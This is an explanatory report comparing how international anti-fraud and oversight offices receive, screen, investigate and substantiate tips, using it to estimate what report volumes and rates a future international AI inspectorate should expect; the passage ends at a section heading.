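# Anonymous tips to international investigators: how many arrive, how many hold up, and what an AI inspectorate should expect

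## What happens to a report between its arrival and a finding?

International organisations such as the European Union, the World Bank and the United Nations run offices that investigate fraud, corruption and misconduct. Much of that work starts with a report, meaning any tip, complaint or allegation sent to these offices. The sender may be an employee, a losing bidder, a national auditor or someone who gives no name. The offices receive hundreds or thousands of reports a year, investigate a minority of them and confirm fewer still.

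An international AI inspectorate would check whether AI developers keep to internationally agreed rules. It would receive reports from laboratory staff and the public, but at first it would have no records of its own to plan from. Its planners could reasonably use figures from offices that have sorted reports about money and misconduct for two decades or more. Those figures are easy to misread, though, because each office counts different things, at different stages, under different names.

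### Four offices and their powers

The European Anti-Fraud Office (OLAF) is part of the European Commission but operates independently (European Commission, *European Anti-Fraud Office*). It may investigate EU spending, customs fraud, and serious misconduct by staff and members of the EU institutions. Anyone can report to it through an online form, the Fraud Notification System (OLAF, 2022). At the end of a case, OLAF can only make recommendations, which it has no power to enforce. In 2025 it issued 141 financial recommendations (to recover money or not pay it out), 46 administrative ones (such as excluding a firm from future funding), 18 disciplinary ones and 11 judicial ones (OLAF, 2026). Between 2021 and 2025 it sent 145 recommendations to national judicial authorities, which have so far taken 73 decisions, 27 of which led to an indictment.

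The World Bank's Integrity Vice Presidency (INT) investigates firms and individuals suspected of fraud, corruption, collusion, coercion or obstruction in Bank-financed projects, and a separate unit within it handles the Bank's own staff and corporate vendors, according to the World Bank's *External Investigations*. INT reviews every complaint, including anonymous ones, according to the *2022 World Bank Group Sanctions System Annual Report*. It cannot punish anyone itself, so it submits cases to the Bank's Office of Suspension and Debarment, which can suspend a firm temporarily and recommend a sanction. If the firm appeals, it gets a fresh hearing before the Sanctions Board. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *The World Bank Group* (2026), the default sanction is debarment with conditional release, which makes the firm ineligible for Bank-financed contracts until it meets set conditions.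 Other development banks often recognise the debarment, so one finding can exclude a contractor from several lenders' projects.

The Global Fund finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and leaves much of the work to implementers, the organisations that carry out its grants in each country. Its Office of the Inspector General investigates fraud, human rights violations and sexual exploitation connected with those grants. Anyone who suspects wrongdoing can use the office's hotline address or web form, according to the Global Fund's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The office does not handle misconduct by the Fund's own employees, which goes to the Chief Ethics Officer, according to outside assessors in the Global Fund's *Strategic Evaluation for the Office of the Inspector General* (2025). That gap would matter for an inspectorate that expected many reports about insiders. When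 the Inspector General's office confirms a case, it agrees corrective actions with the Fund's management and reports to the Board.

At the United Nations, the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) handles these reports. According to OIOS's *Investigations*, its mandate covers personnel and entities of the UN Secretariat, including field missions, and vendors or other third parties who break the rules. Some other UN bodies also use it. UN Women has made OIOS the principal channel for allegations about its programmes and people, and lets those who report leave contact details or stay anonymous. OIOS sends its results and recommendations to the Secretary-General. According to OIOS's *How we investigate*, the office does not decide whether disciplinary proceedings follow.

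### One report, stage by stage

Suppose an accountant at a laboratory equipment supplier learns that a rival won a hospital contract with forged certificates of past work. A World Bank loan pays for the hospital, so she writes to INT.

**Receipt.** Many international investigators follow a non-binding code, the Uniform Principles and Guidelines of the Conference of International Investigators. Under this code, which the assessors of the Global Fund office went through clause by clause, an office accepts all complaints whatever their source, registers them and, where possible, acknowledges them. The accountant's email therefore counts as one of the year's complaints before anyone has judged its merits.

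Her report is confidential if she signs the email and INT shields her name from everyone else, and anonymous if she writes from a throwaway address and INT never learns who she is. The difference matters to both her and the investigator, because a promise of confidentiality protects only people whose names the office holds.

If she had written to OLAF, her email would have become a "piece of information", a category that covers everything from a short anonymous email to a complete legal dossier from a partner authority. Other institutions send information through the same channel. In 2025, information from the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, led OLAF to start 16 assessments and open four investigations. A figure for "reports received" therefore includes more than tips from worried individuals.

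**Intake** is the first assessment, when an office decides whether to investigate a report, refer it or set it aside. INT first checks whether the email concerns a sanctionable practice in a Bank-financed project. The allegation of forged certificates meets this test. If the hospital's money had come from the national budget, INT would have referred her to a body better placed to act. INT then opens a preliminary investigation to see whether the allegation is credible and serious enough for a full one.

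If the allegation misses the threshold at that point, the World Bank has INT work with the Bank's operational staff on the problem. This does not fit neatly with the term "set aside", which means closing a report at intake with neither an investigation nor a referral. The accountant might never hear of an investigation, but the project's managers might still check the certificates.

The other offices have their own ways of deciding which reports to investigate. OLAF calls this stage selection, and its selection team proposes an investigation to the Director-General if it finds "sufficient suspicion". According to UN Today's *Handling unsatisfactory conduct*, OIOS either investigates a report itself or refers it to a responsible official, who reviews it to decide whether an investigation is warranted. A report that OIOS refers can therefore still lead to an investigation opened by someone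 else.

INT then opens a full administrative investigation. The investigators are not police, and their access to a contractor's books depends largely on the rules and contracts the contractor accepted. In the accountant's case, they would ask the hospitals named on the certificates whether the work took place. Under the common code, investigators should examine evidence on both sides and give the accused a chance to explain.

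The office that receives a report does not always run the investigation. At the end of 2025, the Global Fund's Inspector General had 38 active cases. In 18 of them, the implementers' own oversight staff led the work while the Inspector General's staff monitored it.

INT gives each completed investigation one of three labels. A case is substantiated if the evidence makes the misconduct more likely than not, unsubstantiated if the evidence can neither prove nor disprove the allegation, and unfounded if the allegation has no basis in fact. An unsubstantiated allegation can still be true, though a reader may take the label to mean "false". If the hospitals named on the certificates have closed and their records are gone, the accountant's case will end as unsubstantiated even if she is right.

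**Action by someone else.** If the certificates turn out to be forgeries, INT writes a final investigation report for the Bank's President. If the evidence suggests that someone broke a member country's law, INT can also send a referral report to national authorities. It can also submit a sanctions case to the Office of Suspension and Debarment, which returned several matters to INT in fiscal year 2025 because the evidence was insufficient, according to Mayer Brown.

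An annual count can come from any of these stages. OIOS describes its procedure on its investigations page without giving counts. The other three offices use the following names for the stages.

| Office | Receipt and intake | Investigation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLAF | Pieces of information received; selections | Investigations opened; investigations concluded | Recommendations issued |
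| World Bank (INT) | Complaints received; actionable complaints | External investigations opened; external investigations completed | Sanctions cases and settlements submitted |
| Global Fund | Complaints received | Cases opened; cases closed | Cases substantiated, wholly or partly |

OLAF's count of selections is easy to confuse with its count of reports received. Wahl (2026), in *The OLAF Report 2025*, a summary for the EU criminal law journal eucrim, writes that OLAF opened 254 investigations after analysing "over 1140 reports". That number refers to OLAF's 1,142 selections in 2025; the office had received 4,961 pieces of information. The investigations opened equal 22% of selections and 5% of everything received, calculated from OLAF's counts for 2025.

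The World Bank's count of investigations covers only external cases, which concern firms and individuals on Bank projects. Its complaint total probably also includes reports about Bank staff, since INT handles both. If so, dividing investigations by complaints slightly understates how often INT opens a case.

### Three rates

Three ratios connect the stages:

- The **opening rate** is investigations opened divided by reports received, or reports assessed, in the same period.
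- The **substantiation rate** is substantiated cases divided by investigations closed.
- The **end-to-end yield** is substantiated cases divided by all reports received.

If an office receives 1,000 reports, investigates 100 and substantiates 50, its opening rate is 10% (100 of 1,000), its substantiation rate is 50% (50 of 100) and its end-to-end yield is 5% (50 of 1,000). A press officer who says that half of all investigations confirm wrongdoing and a critic who says that 95% of reports lead to no confirmed wrongdoing would both be right, because one is counting investigations and the other is counting reports. For a single batch of reports, where each investigation stems from one report, the yield is the opening rate multiplied by the substantiation rate.

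The office's findings don't show how many of the 1,000 reports were true. It investigated 50 without confirming them and never investigated 900 others. Some of those 900 will have been accurate but outside its mandate, or about sums too small to pursue.

The substantiation rate also depends heavily on how selective the office is. If the same office opened only the 40 most promising reports and confirmed 32 of them, its substantiation rate would rise to 80% (32 of 40). Its yield would fall to 3.2% (32 of 1,000), and 18 cases of wrongdoing that it would otherwise have confirmed would go unconfirmed. A high substantiation rate may reflect good reports, a strict intake or both, and a reader cannot tell which from the rate alone.

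OLAF's recommendations should not be counted as substantiated cases, because one investigation can produce several recommendations and another none. In 2025, OLAF concluded 209 investigations and issued 216 recommendations. The ratio of recommendations to investigations, 103%, is therefore not a success rate.

### Why yearly ratios are approximate

The imaginary office followed one batch of 1,000 reports, which statisticians call a cohort, to the end. Annual reports instead mostly count the events of a single year, such as how many reports arrived and how many investigations opened or closed. An investigation that closes in March may have opened two years earlier, based on an email that was already old.

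The Global Fund's counts show that its investigators often close cases opened in earlier years. They began 2023 with 83 open cases. They opened 32 and closed 56 that year, opened 26 and closed 45 in 2024, and opened 25 and closed 27 in 2025, which left 38 open. Over the three years they closed 128 cases and opened 83, so at least 45 of the closed cases dated from before 2023. Dividing a year's closures by its openings therefore doesn't give a completion rate. For 2024 the result would be 173% (45 of 26, calculated from the Fund's counts), because the closures included older cases.

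Cases also carry over from one year to the next at later stages. In fiscal 2025 (July 2024 to June 2025), the World Bank's suspension office reviewed 20 cases, although INT submitted only 19 that year, because some had come in the year before. OLAF and the Global Fund use calendar years, so their "2025" covers different months from the Bank's.

Reports and cases also do not match one to one. If five employees write about the same tender, the office may log five reports and open one case. Other cases begin without a report. The Global Fund's investigators opened 25 cases in 2025, but two came from a pilot review in which they looked for procurement risks themselves, so at most 23 can have started with a complaint. An office can also combine cases when it publishes its findings, as the Global Fund's did when it published the results of two investigations in a single report.

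These problems affect the three rates to different degrees. The substantiation rate is the least distorted, because its numerator and denominator describe the same closed cases. The Global Fund's published 52% for 2025 is 14 cases, substantiated wholly or partly, out of the 27 it closed. The opening rate is slightly distorted, since a report that arrives in December may become a case in February. The end-to-end yield is the most distorted, especially when the number of reports changes from year to year. Complaints to the Global Fund fell from 531 in 2024 to 416 in 2025. Calculated from its counts, the 14 substantiated cases equal 3.4% of the 2025 complaints and 2.6% of the 2024 complaints, but some of the 14 may well stem from complaints made before 2024. The true yield of the 2025 complaints will be known only when every case they led to has closed.

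## How many reports arrive each year?

OLAF received 4,961 reports in 2025, or about 95 a week. The Global Fund's Inspector General received 416, about eight a week. The totals for the World Bank and the UN fall between these two.

| Office | Reports received | Period | The office's own term |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLAF | 4,961 | January to December 2025 | Pieces of information |
| World Bank (INT) | 4,268 | July 2024 to June 2025 | Complaints |
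| UN (OIOS), outside peace operations | 1,036 | July 2024 to June 2025 | Reports of misconduct |
| UN (OIOS), peace operations | 846 | January to December 2025 | Reports of alleged misconduct |
| Global Fund | 416 | January to December 2025 | Complaints |

The UN has two rows because its Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) reports on peace operations separately. *Activities of the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (2025) covers the UN Secretariat and bodies such as UN Women and the agency for Palestine refugees from July 2024 to June 2025. *Activities of the Office of Internal Oversight Services on peace operations* (2026) covers peacekeeping and political missions in calendar year 2025. The two counts add up to 1,882, which gives a fair idea of how much reaches OIOS in a year but is not the total for any actual twelve months, because the periods overlap only in the first half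 of 2025.

If the table counted OLAF's 1,142 selections (completed assessments) instead of arrivals, OLAF would fall from first to third, behind the UN. OLAF receives more than four pieces of information for every selection, perhaps because several often concern the same matter or an investigation already under way.

The World Bank's figure and the UN's first figure are the oldest in the table. In August 2026, the latest report on the World Bank's *Annual Reports* page was for fiscal 2025. The Bank's sanctions bodies published that year's report in December 2025, according to the World Bank Group Sanctions Board's *Sanctions Board Insights* (2026), so the count for July 2025 to June 2026 may appear around the end of 2026.

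### What people report

Many of the reports these offices receive concern staff conduct rather than fraud or corruption. Of the 846 reports about UN peace operations in 2025, OIOS classed 45% as personnel matters, 36% as fraud and corruption, and 25% (213) as prohibited conduct, which means discrimination, harassment or abuse of authority. The shares add up to more than 100% because one report can contain several allegations. Personnel matters range from assault to unauthorised outside jobs and failure to meet private legal obligations. An AI inspectorate that invited reports from laboratory staff would probably receive some workplace grievances too, whatever purpose its founding treaty gave it.

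Even the fraud reports are often about small sums and individual employees. Of the 846 reports OIOS received, 275 (about a third) were about fraud and corruption unrelated to procurement. The most common types included medical insurance fraud, irregular recruitment, theft of equipment, forgery, and false claims for travel or leave.

The insurance cases also show how one scheme can lead to many investigations. In the UN mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 57 investigations dealt with irregularities in 1,413 medical insurance claims and implicated 57 staff members. Another 49 investigations were still going on when OIOS wrote its report. OIOS also found that three medical providers had colluded with staff to produce irregular claims. It does not link these investigations to a number of incoming reports, but a single scheme could sharply raise the total at an office that logs each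 suspect separately.

A total can also hide opposite trends. OIOS says reports about peace operations are increasing, but new investigations into sexual exploitation and abuse fell by 48% in 2025, to 65. The fall may reflect less abuse, fewer victims coming forward, or both, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Why the Global Fund's count more than doubled and then fell

The Global Fund gives figures for six years, which is long enough to show how much the number of reports can change while an office's basic job stays the same. The percentages below are calculated from the Fund's counts, except the 2025 percentage, which the office published.

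| Year | Reports received | Change from the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 207 | |
| 2021 | 301 | +45% (94 more than 207) |
| 2022 | 358 | +19% (57 more than 301) |
| 2023 | 443 | +24% (85 more than 358) |
| 2024 | 531 | +20% (88 more than 443) |
| 2025 | 416 | −22% (115 fewer than 531) |

Between 2020 and 2024 the annual count rose by 157%, from 207 to 531. Fraud in the Fund's programmes is unlikely to have grown that fast. Spending also grew, but probably by much less. The Fund's investment in health and community systems, one part of its grants, was 35% larger in its seventh grant cycle than in its sixth.

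Some of the apparent growth comes from the choice of starting year. The Inspector General's office says that complaints also dropped early in the COVID-19 pandemic, so 2020 was probably unusually quiet and part of the 45% rise in 2021 was probably a recovery. From 2021 to 2024, the number still rose 76%, from 301 to 531. Jumps like the one in 2021 also happen elsewhere. Reports to the International Organization for Migration, the UN's migration agency, rose 45%, from 1,931 to 2,803.

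The fall in 2025 is more informative because the office suggests a cause and says which sources reported less. Numbers were similar to 2024 until March, when they dipped. The office thinks the likely cause was the disruption of funding across global health. For the first time, the Fund cut country allocations that its Board had already approved. The Inspector General's office also paused its country audits early in the year so that programmes could concentrate on staying in operation.

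Notably fewer complaints came from four countries that usually account for a large share of them. Whistleblowers reported less, and so did the Fund's Secretariat, which the office attributes to reduced engagement with countries. Reports from implementers and in-country assurance partners held steady.

That pattern fits the office's explanation fairly well. If there had been less fraud, the assurance partners should have noticed less of it too. The groups that reported less include the Secretariat, whose staff depend on contact with a country to know what is happening there. In one recent case, after the Fund's country team for Tanzania raised concerns, investigators found fraud in the way a main grant recipient had selected partner organisations. A contract worth more than $4 million was awarded despite low evaluation scores. With less contact, a case like that might never have reached the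 investigators.

However, the office calls its explanation only likely and gives no figures for each source, so readers can't tell how much of the drop came from whistleblowers and how much from the Secretariat. Some of the drop may also reflect less wrongdoing, because a programme that has lost part of its budget holds fewer tenders that someone could rig.

Outreach and language can also change the number of reports. In 2025 the office trained more than 360 people in four anti-fraud sessions for implementers and other partners, and it plans six sessions for 2026. If those people learn to recognise a rigged tender and where to report it, complaints could rise without any change in the amount of fraud. The Fund's reporting channels work in English, French, Spanish and Russian. The Fund finances grants in Mozambique and Angola, where the official language is Portuguese, and a health worker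 there who speaks none of the four languages may find it harder to report fraud.

The office's long-term aim is to rely less on whistleblowers and find more of the fraud itself. If it succeeds, more cases will start with the investigators' own analysis, and so the number of reports will be an even poorer measure of how much fraud there is.

An annual count therefore depends on how much wrongdoing there is and on how many people know about an office, can reach it and are in a position to see something. The Global Fund's figures don't separate these factors, so the drop from 531 to 416 doesn't necessarily mean that wrongdoing fell by 22%.

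### Why the World Bank receives ten times as many

The World Bank's 4,268 reports are about ten times the Global Fund's 416, although both offices take reports from anyone. The World Bank's count also varies from year to year. The *2022 World Bank Group Sanctions System Annual Report* gives 3,380 complaint submissions for fiscal 2022. The count rose 47% (calculated) to 4,984 by fiscal 2024, then fell 14% (calculated) to 4,268 in fiscal 2025.

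The Global Fund's explanation for its own fall can account for at most part of the Bank's, because the Bank was already eight months into fiscal 2025 when the Fund's complaints began to dip in March.

Mayer Brown's summary of the fiscal 2025 report is confusing because it opens by mentioning higher complaint volumes but then gives figures that show a fall in total complaints. The number of "actionable" complaints did rise, from 354 to 371.

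Much of the tenfold gap comes from complaints the Bank could not act on. Only 8.7% of its complaints in fiscal 2025 were actionable (371 of 4,268, calculated). Most of the rest probably either concerned matters that INT has no power to investigate, such as projects the Bank did not finance, or contained too little information. The Bank is far better known than the Global Fund and lends to governments for everything from roads to schools, so someone angry about corruption in a ministry may well write to it without knowing whose money the ministry was spending. The Global Fund pays for programmes against three diseases, and the people most likely to have heard of its hotline work in those programmes.

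The two offices also count different things. The Bank's total probably includes complaints about its own staff. The Global Fund's 416 should not include complaints about its employees, which go to another office.

The Bank's 371 actionable complaints are not directly comparable with the Global Fund's 416, because only the Bank's figure is limited to complaints that passed a screening test. The number of investigations opened is a better comparison. INT opened 65 external investigations in fiscal 2025, and the Global Fund opened 25 cases in 2025. The Bank therefore opened less than three times as many investigations as the Global Fund, although it received ten times as many reports.

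Somebody still has to read the other 3,897 complaints, of course. For planning an intake desk, the larger number is the right one.

### Reports per billion dollars

The World Bank also handles far more money than the Global Fund, and adjusting for that reverses their ranking. According to the World Bank's *2026 - Climate Finance Update* (2026), the Bank Group's $48 billion of climate finance made up 44% of its commitments in fiscal 2026, which implies a total of about $109 billion. The Global Fund raised $12 billion in its latest three-year fundraising cycle, or about $4 billion a year.

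| | World Bank | Global Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in a year | 4,268 | 416 |
| Money in a year (calculated) | About $109 billion | About $4 billion |
| Reports per $1 billion (calculated) | 39 | 104 |

On this measure the Global Fund receives between two and three times as many reports as the Bank.

The inputs are rough because the money and the complaints cover different periods. The Bank's money figure is for the year after its complaints. The Global Fund's is for a coming grant cycle, while its 2025 complaints concerned grants from earlier fundraising. Commitments are also spent over time, so a loan approved this year may pay for construction over the next five, and complaints about that work will arrive as it is built. The total value of projects under way would be a better denominator for both organisations.

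Even so, the reversal probably holds. The Bank would match the Global Fund's 104 reports per billion dollars only if its fiscal 2025 commitments were about $41 billion, well under half of the following year's, which seems unlikely.

One plausible reason for the difference is how the money is spent. A single large loan to a finance ministry may involve a handful of officials. The same sum spent on medicines, clinic salaries and training workshops involves thousands of people, and each purchase has losing bidders and disgruntled employees. If that is right, the number of reports depends more on how many people can see the money being spent than on the amount.

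Scaling by dollars makes even less sense for OIOS. Nearly half of its reports on peace operations concern personnel matters, so the number of people it covers would be a better basis. OLAF polices customs revenue as well as EU spending, and no single budget figure covers both. An AI inspectorate would be closer to OIOS because it would have no grants to oversee. Its planners would first need to know how many people work where they could see a breach of the rules.

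## What share is set aside before an investigation, and on what grounds?

Most reports never lead to an investigation by the office that receives them. In the latest published years, the share not investigated ranged from 63% for UN peace operations (530 of 846 in 2025) to 98% for the World Bank (4,203 of 4,268 in fiscal 2025), calculated from the offices' counts. Far fewer reports are set aside in the strict sense, meaning they are neither investigated nor referred. OIOS, which counts filed and referred reports separately, filed about a quarter of its reports "for information" and referred a larger share to other bodies.

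| Office and period | Reports received | Investigations opened | Opening rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN (OIOS), peace operations, January to December 2025 | 846 | 316 | 37% |
| UN (OIOS), outside peace operations, July 2024 to June 2025 | 1,036 | 241 | 23% |
| Global Fund, January to December 2025 | 416 | 25 | 6.0% |
| OLAF, January to December 2025 | 4,961 | 254 | 5.1% |
| World Bank (INT), July 2024 to June 2025 | 4,268 | 65 | 1.5% |

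OIOS published the two UN percentages, and the other percentages here are calculated from the offices' counts. The Global Fund's rate drops from 6.0% to 5.5% (23 of 416) without the two cases that came from the investigators' own review. Its rate for 2023 to 2025 as a whole was also 6.0%, with 83 cases opened and 1,390 reports received.

The highest rate in the table is about 25 times the lowest. The gap probably has more to do with what each office may investigate, how it tests reports, who sends them and what it counts as an investigation of its own than with any difference in honesty between UN staff and the people who write to the World Bank.

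### What each office asks of a report

The Global Fund's test has the clearest wording. Its investigators assess whether each allegation is credible (believable), verifiable (they have some way to check it) and material (it matters enough to justify the work). The Global Fund says they generally investigate allegations that meet all three criteria and fall within their mandate.

Suppose a clinic worker writes that malaria drugs are disappearing. If she names the warehouse, the batch and the week, investigators can compare delivery notes with stock records. If she writes only that everyone in the ministry steals, she may well be right, but investigators have nothing to check. And if the missing batch was worth $200, the office may not investigate even if she could prove the theft.

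Because a report has to pass every test, few get through even when no single test is very strict. If the three tests were independent and each let through 39% of reports, only 6% would pass all three (0.39 × 0.39 × 0.39), which is the Global Fund's actual rate. In practice the tests overlap, since a detailed report tends to look more credible and be easier to check. Still, if an office opens cases on only 6% of its reports, that doesn't mean the other 94% are worthless.

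In 2025 the Fund's investigators also began using AI tools to help assess complaints. The office says the tools have reduced manual work, but that doesn't show whether they help it pick the right complaints.

OLAF's selection unit looks for sufficient suspicion of something within the office's mandate. OLAF says the unit analyses incoming information "of potential investigative interest", which suggests that an earlier, rougher sort removes messages with no bearing on OLAF's work. That would explain part of the drop from pieces of information to selections. In 2025 OLAF opened 254 investigations from 1,142 selections, or 22% (calculated). This is close to the UN's 23%, so much of the gap between the two offices' rates in the table above may come from where each starts counting.

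OLAF also contacts the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which prosecutes crimes against the EU budget, before deciding whether to investigate a report. It does this partly to avoid duplicating that office's work. However, OLAF says more frequent contact in 2025 led it to open more complementary investigations, which run alongside the prosecutors' own. Checking with another office at intake can therefore add cases as well as remove them.

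The World Bank's investigators first check whether a report falls within their mandate, and most do not. In the preliminary investigation that follows for the rest, they consider the seriousness of the allegation, its possible effect on development, the credibility of the complainant, the availability of corroborating evidence and the amount of money involved, according to the World Bank. The figures below for fiscal 2020 come from the World Bank Group (2021), and those for 2024 and 2025 from Mayer Brown. All percentages are calculated from their counts.

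| | Fiscal 2020 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 2,598 | 4,984 | 4,268 |
| Passed the first step | 429 (17% of reports) | 354 (7%) | 371 (9%) |
| Full external investigations opened | 46 (11% of those that passed) | 56 (16%) | 65 (18%) |

The middle row counts preliminary investigations of firms and individuals for 2020 and "actionable" complaints for the later years, which may not be exactly the same thing. If the two are roughly equivalent, the Bank received 1,670 more reports in 2025 than in 2020 but 58 fewer that it could act on. The whole increase would then consist of reports that the investigators had no power to pursue or that belonged with someone else.

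The UN Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) sends each report down one of three routes or keeps it under review. One OIOS account gives the outcomes for reports outside peace operations from July 2024 to June 2025, and another covers peace operations in 2025.

| Outcome at intake | Outside peace operations (1,036 reports) | Peace operations (846 reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned for investigation | 241 (23%) | 316 (37%) |
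| Referred or redirected | 508 (49%) | 292 (35%) |
| Filed for information | 250 (24%) | 198 (23%) |
| Still under review | 37 (4%) | 40 (5%, calculated) |

The share that OIOS filed is almost the same in both columns. The opening rate is 14 percentage points higher for peace operations because the referral rate is 14 points lower, so OIOS doesn't seem to have applied a stricter standard to one set of reports. It may have had fewer places to send the reports about peacekeepers. Outside peace operations, many reports may be about UN agencies that have their own investigators.

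### Why an office may turn down a true report

The World Bank reports that nearly 85% of the complaints INT received in fiscal 2019 were outside its mandate or belonged in another channel, making this the most common reason for setting complaints aside there. A complaint can be set aside on these grounds even if it is accurate.

Vagueness is a different problem, because more information can fix it. A single message that a contractor is corrupt may be too little to investigate, but several messages about the same project may justify reviewing the files. After multiple complaints about one of the largest projects the World Bank had financed in Africa, INT did a desk review of the contracts and found strong signs that firms had submitted forged experience certificates. It then opened a full investigation, and later a second one. According to the World Bank Group, by 2020 investigators had looked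 into eight firms and 17 contracts worth about $50 million, and had found evidence of about $500,000 in bribes to at least 35 officials.

This is a good reason for an office to keep the reports it sets aside searchable. If staff had been unable to find the first complaint about that project, the next reader would have had one complaint instead of two.

An office is most likely to misjudge a report when it sets it aside as too small, because it has to guess the size of a matter before investigating it. In another World Bank case, INT received a report that one winning bidder for a gas boiler contract in eastern Europe was underqualified, which sounded like a disappointed competitor's complaint about a single tender. The investigation found more than 40 false documents in three bid packages, including bank guarantees, financial statements and staff training certificates, and led to one firm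 that had reportedly prepared all of them. The Bank's Sanctions Board debarred the firm for at least six years. INT evidently chose well here, but nobody can count the equally modest reports that would have led to similar findings but didn't get a full investigation.

OIOS doesn't investigate some reports because another body is better placed to handle them. Its annual figures don't show what recipients do with the reports it refers, so they give only a range for the share investigated by anyone. Outside peace operations, that share is between 23%, if none of the 508 referrals led to an investigation, and 72%, if all of them did (241 to 749 of 1,036, calculated). For peace operations, the range is 37% to 72% (316 to 608 of 846, calculated).

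The offices also differ in what they count as a referral and what they count as a case. The Global Fund counts investigations it leaves to implementers' oversight staff among its own cases, while OIOS counts a report it passes to another part of the UN Secretariat as a referral. Two offices could therefore treat the same reports in much the same way and publish quite different opening rates.

Staff time also affects how many reports are set aside, although it isn't a criterion in any of the tests above. The Global Fund's plan for 2026 includes an estimated 18 high-impact cases based on allegations, but nobody can know in advance how many reports will deserve that treatment. At OIOS, a 2023 analysis found critical gaps in investigative capacity. The General Assembly approved more posts, but hiring restrictions have left most of them unfilled. An office short of staff will probably refer or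 file some reports that it would otherwise investigate.

An intake decision is therefore a judgement about powers, evidence, size and time, not a finding that the allegation is false. The World Bank calls an allegation unfounded only after an investigation. Some reports that offices set aside are certainly mistaken or malicious, but the counts don't show how many.

### How much depends on who sends the report

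The European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO) breaks down its intake by source, and the differences are very large. The figures below are for 2025, with percentages calculated from its counts.

| Source | Reports received | Cases opened | Cases as a share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| National authorities | 2,107 | 1,661 | 79% |
| EU institutions, bodies, offices and agencies | 143 | 102 | 71% |
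| The prosecutors' own initiative | 87 | 59 | 68% |
| Private parties | 4,629 | 208 | 4.5% |
| Total | 6,966 | 2,030 | 29% |

Private parties sent two-thirds of the reports (4,629 of 6,966) but accounted for a tenth of the cases (208 of 2,030). A report from a national authority was over 17 times as likely to lead to a case. Yearly ratios of cases to reports are approximate, but the imprecision is far too small to explain this gap.

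Preparation probably explains much of it. A tax or customs authority has usually checked its own records before it writes to a prosecutor, and it knows which crimes the prosecutor may pursue. A private person may have seen one odd invoice, and may not know that the EPPO handles only crimes against the EU's financial interests. The World Bank's investigators benefit from similar preparation because one of their main sources is the Bank's own operational staff, who supervise the contracts and know what a normal one looks like.

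The figures don't show how much of the gap comes from reports that were outside the prosecutors' powers and how much from reports that contained too little information. They also don't show that private parties are less honest. An office that ignored private reports would lose many cases. The 208 cases that began with a private report are more than three times the 65 external investigations that the World Bank opened in fiscal 2025.

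The 4.5% covers private parties who gave their names as well as those who didn't, so it isn't a rate for anonymous reports alone. A company whose lawyers send a signed complaint with 50 pages of shipping records is a private party too. OLAF noticed a significant increase in information from private sources in 2025, often detailed and substantiated, and mainly about customs, VAT and online trade. Most of the EPPO's anonymous reports are probably among the 4,629, since an office can't easily attribute an unsigned message to a public authority.

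An office's opening rate depends on who sends it reports as well as on the standards it applies. If national authorities had sent nothing, the EPPO's opening rate would have been 7.6% (369 of 4,859, calculated) instead of 29%, even if its staff had judged the remaining reports in the same way.

An AI inspectorate that heard mainly from laboratory staff and the public would receive no such cases that someone else had already checked, at least until national AI regulators began to send them. Its planners should expect a rate much closer to the one for private parties than to the EPPO's total. Laboratory employees might do better than the average private correspondent, because they can see internal documents and may know the rules well, but the EPPO's category for private parties is too broad to test that.

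### One person and 16,245 reports

The Integrity Committee, a small US oversight body, is an extreme example of how few reports lead to a completed investigation. It investigates noncriminal allegations against inspectors general, the watchdogs inside US federal agencies, and their senior staff. The committee received 16,245 reports from October 2020 to March 2025, according to *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal bodies for Congress. Those reports resulted in 460 cases for review (2.8% of reports), and the committee completed 15 investigations (0.09%). The percentages are calculated from GAO's counts.

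The committee's narrow mandate probably explains most of this. The committee covers only inspectors general, certain senior members of their offices, and the two top officials of the Office of Special Counsel, an agency that protects federal employees from reprisals. It does not handle complaints about ordinary civil servants. Some of the 460 cases may also have led to investigations elsewhere, because the Office of Special Counsel takes over allegations of banned employment practices and the Justice Department takes over criminal ones.

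GAO was worried by how much of the intake process depended on one person. A programme manager reads the incoming reports and decides which ones go forward. Under the committee's standards, its legal counsel must confirm any decision that a report is frivolous, meaning so irrelevant and unsupported that it isn't worth considering. GAO learned that counsel did not do these reviews. In January 2021 the committee's chair had left the decision to the programme manager alone, but counsel had not documented the change and the written standards still required a second review. The rejected reports stayed in a subfolder labelled "Frivolous" in the manager's mailbox. Counsel told GAO that committee meeting agendas included some information about these reports, in case a member wanted to know more.

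GAO looked at two comparable offices, and both have more than one person review complaints. At the Defense Department's inspector general, investigators and managers review each complaint before leaders decide what to do with it. At the Agriculture Department's inspector general, hotline analysts read complaints first, and managers review them before anyone opens a case.

GAO warned that cases with merit could go uninvestigated, but it didn't show that any had. It drew its random sample of 79 from cases the committee had opened, so the audit didn't test the 15,785 reports that never became cases. A fairly small check could have put an upper limit on how many of those reports deserved a review. If a second reader had read 300 of them at random and found none that did, GAO could have said with about 95% confidence that the share was below 1%, or fewer than about 158 reports. That is still a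 lot compared with 460 cases, so a larger sample would have been better.

The audit also found weaknesses after intake. GAO estimated from its sample that 76% of cases missed at least one timing requirement, such as the rule that members should have a written legal analysis a week before they meet. A member who first hears the analysis at the meeting has little chance to question a proposal to close the case. In an estimated 4% of cases, the summary members received did not record that a colleague had stepped aside because of a possible conflict of interest.

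GAO then examined five completed investigations, which it chose for variety, so they aren't a representative sample. Other inspectors general's offices had investigated for the committee, and they had failed to send 37 of the 90 monthly progress updates they owed. All five investigations exceeded the legal time limit. In four, GAO found that the committee's final report differed from the investigators' conclusions. One team concluded that an official had lacked candour in answering their questions. The committee blamed the four years that had passed since the events, found the allegation unsubstantiated, and didn't address the disagreement in its final report.

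GAO made eight recommendations. The first would restore the second reading by having legal counsel review potentially frivolous reports and record a conclusion each time. The council of inspectors general, which the committee belongs to, agreed to all eight.

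## What share of investigated cases is substantiated?

The Global Fund's Inspector General reported wholly or partly substantiating 14 of the 27 cases it closed in 2025 (52%). Other bodies' figures look similar but measure something else, such as recommendations issued or cases referred for punishment. The share of investigations counted as successful ranges from about a third to all of them, depending on the body and the measure.

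### The Global Fund's 14 cases

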